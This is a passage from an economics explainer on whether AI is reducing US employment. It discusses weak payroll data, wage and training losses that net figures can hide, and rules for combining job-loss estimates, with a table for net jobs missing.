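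Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised September and October down by a combined 78,000. Contractors in specialised non-residential trades added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Both groups benefit from data-centre building, and without their gains payrolls would have fallen by about 21,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* an expectation that employers will continue to hire and dismiss few people for another year. One month's figures are noisy, but three weak months fit that expectation.

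### What a net figure near zero can hide

Suppose AI prevents 100 analyst jobs that would have paid $70,000 and creates 100 jobs that pay $40,000. The net change in employment is zero, but workers earn $3 million less a year in total. Peng found that the pay gap between workers under 30 and experienced workers widened by about 3.3 percentage points in occupations one standard deviation more exposed to substitution, which may be a sign of such losses. ADP payroll records, by contrast, show no clear difference in base pay.

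The effects of lost training take longer to appear. Suppose a profession normally hires 1,000 juniors a year, and 400 of them become senior staff five years later. If it hires only 700 and the other 300 find steady jobs in shops, total employment is unchanged. But from the sixth year on, the profession gains 120 fewer senior staff a year. Employers may then complain of a shortage of experienced people, and few will trace it to the earlier cut in hiring.

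Lasting harm is better documented among people who lose jobs than among people who are never hired. According to Lichtenberg (2026), two other Goldman economists, Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, used four decades of individual records to study workers displaced by technology. They found that the harm could last for years, though recent graduates may be the best equipped to recover. Such a study leaves out people who were never hired because it starts from a job loss.

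### Combining estimates without double counting

The methods in the previous sections often count the same job. A 23-year-old whom a bank did not hire as an analyst could be part of the white-collar trend gap, the payroll gap among young workers and the bank's answer to a survey. Six rules prevent most of the errors:

1. Add estimates only if they cover different people or jobs. Two estimates for the same group are a check on each other.
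2. Put every estimate on the same dates and in the same units. Goldman's 16,000 is a monthly flow, while its 319,000 is a total built up since 2022.
3. Do not add layoffs to a trend gap, which already includes them.
4. Subtract only those AI jobs that the gap leaves out, such as construction jobs in the case of the white-collar gap.
5. Count a person who found other work as an offset only if that job would not otherwise have existed.
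6. Do not add jobs in specialities that never appeared to the gap in the occupation or industry where they would have been.

Applied to the white-collar gap and data-centre construction, the rules give

net jobs missing = office gap × AI's share of it − construction jobs above trend × share that are truly extra

The table uses the gap of 1.5 million and Goldman's 319,000. It includes jobs lost to layoffs. A negative number means AI has added jobs on balance.

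| AI's share of the office gap | No construction jobs are extra | Half are extra | All are extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 150,000 | −10,000 | −169,000 |
| One-third | 500,000 | 341,000 | 181,000 |
| Two-thirds | 1,000,000 | 841,000 | 681,000 |

AI's share of the gap matters more than any other number in the table and is also the hardest to estimate. The calculation still leaves out jobs in other industries that cheaper services and higher incomes may have created, or that weaker spending may have removed. Both are part of the effect shared by all groups, which comparisons between groups cancel out.
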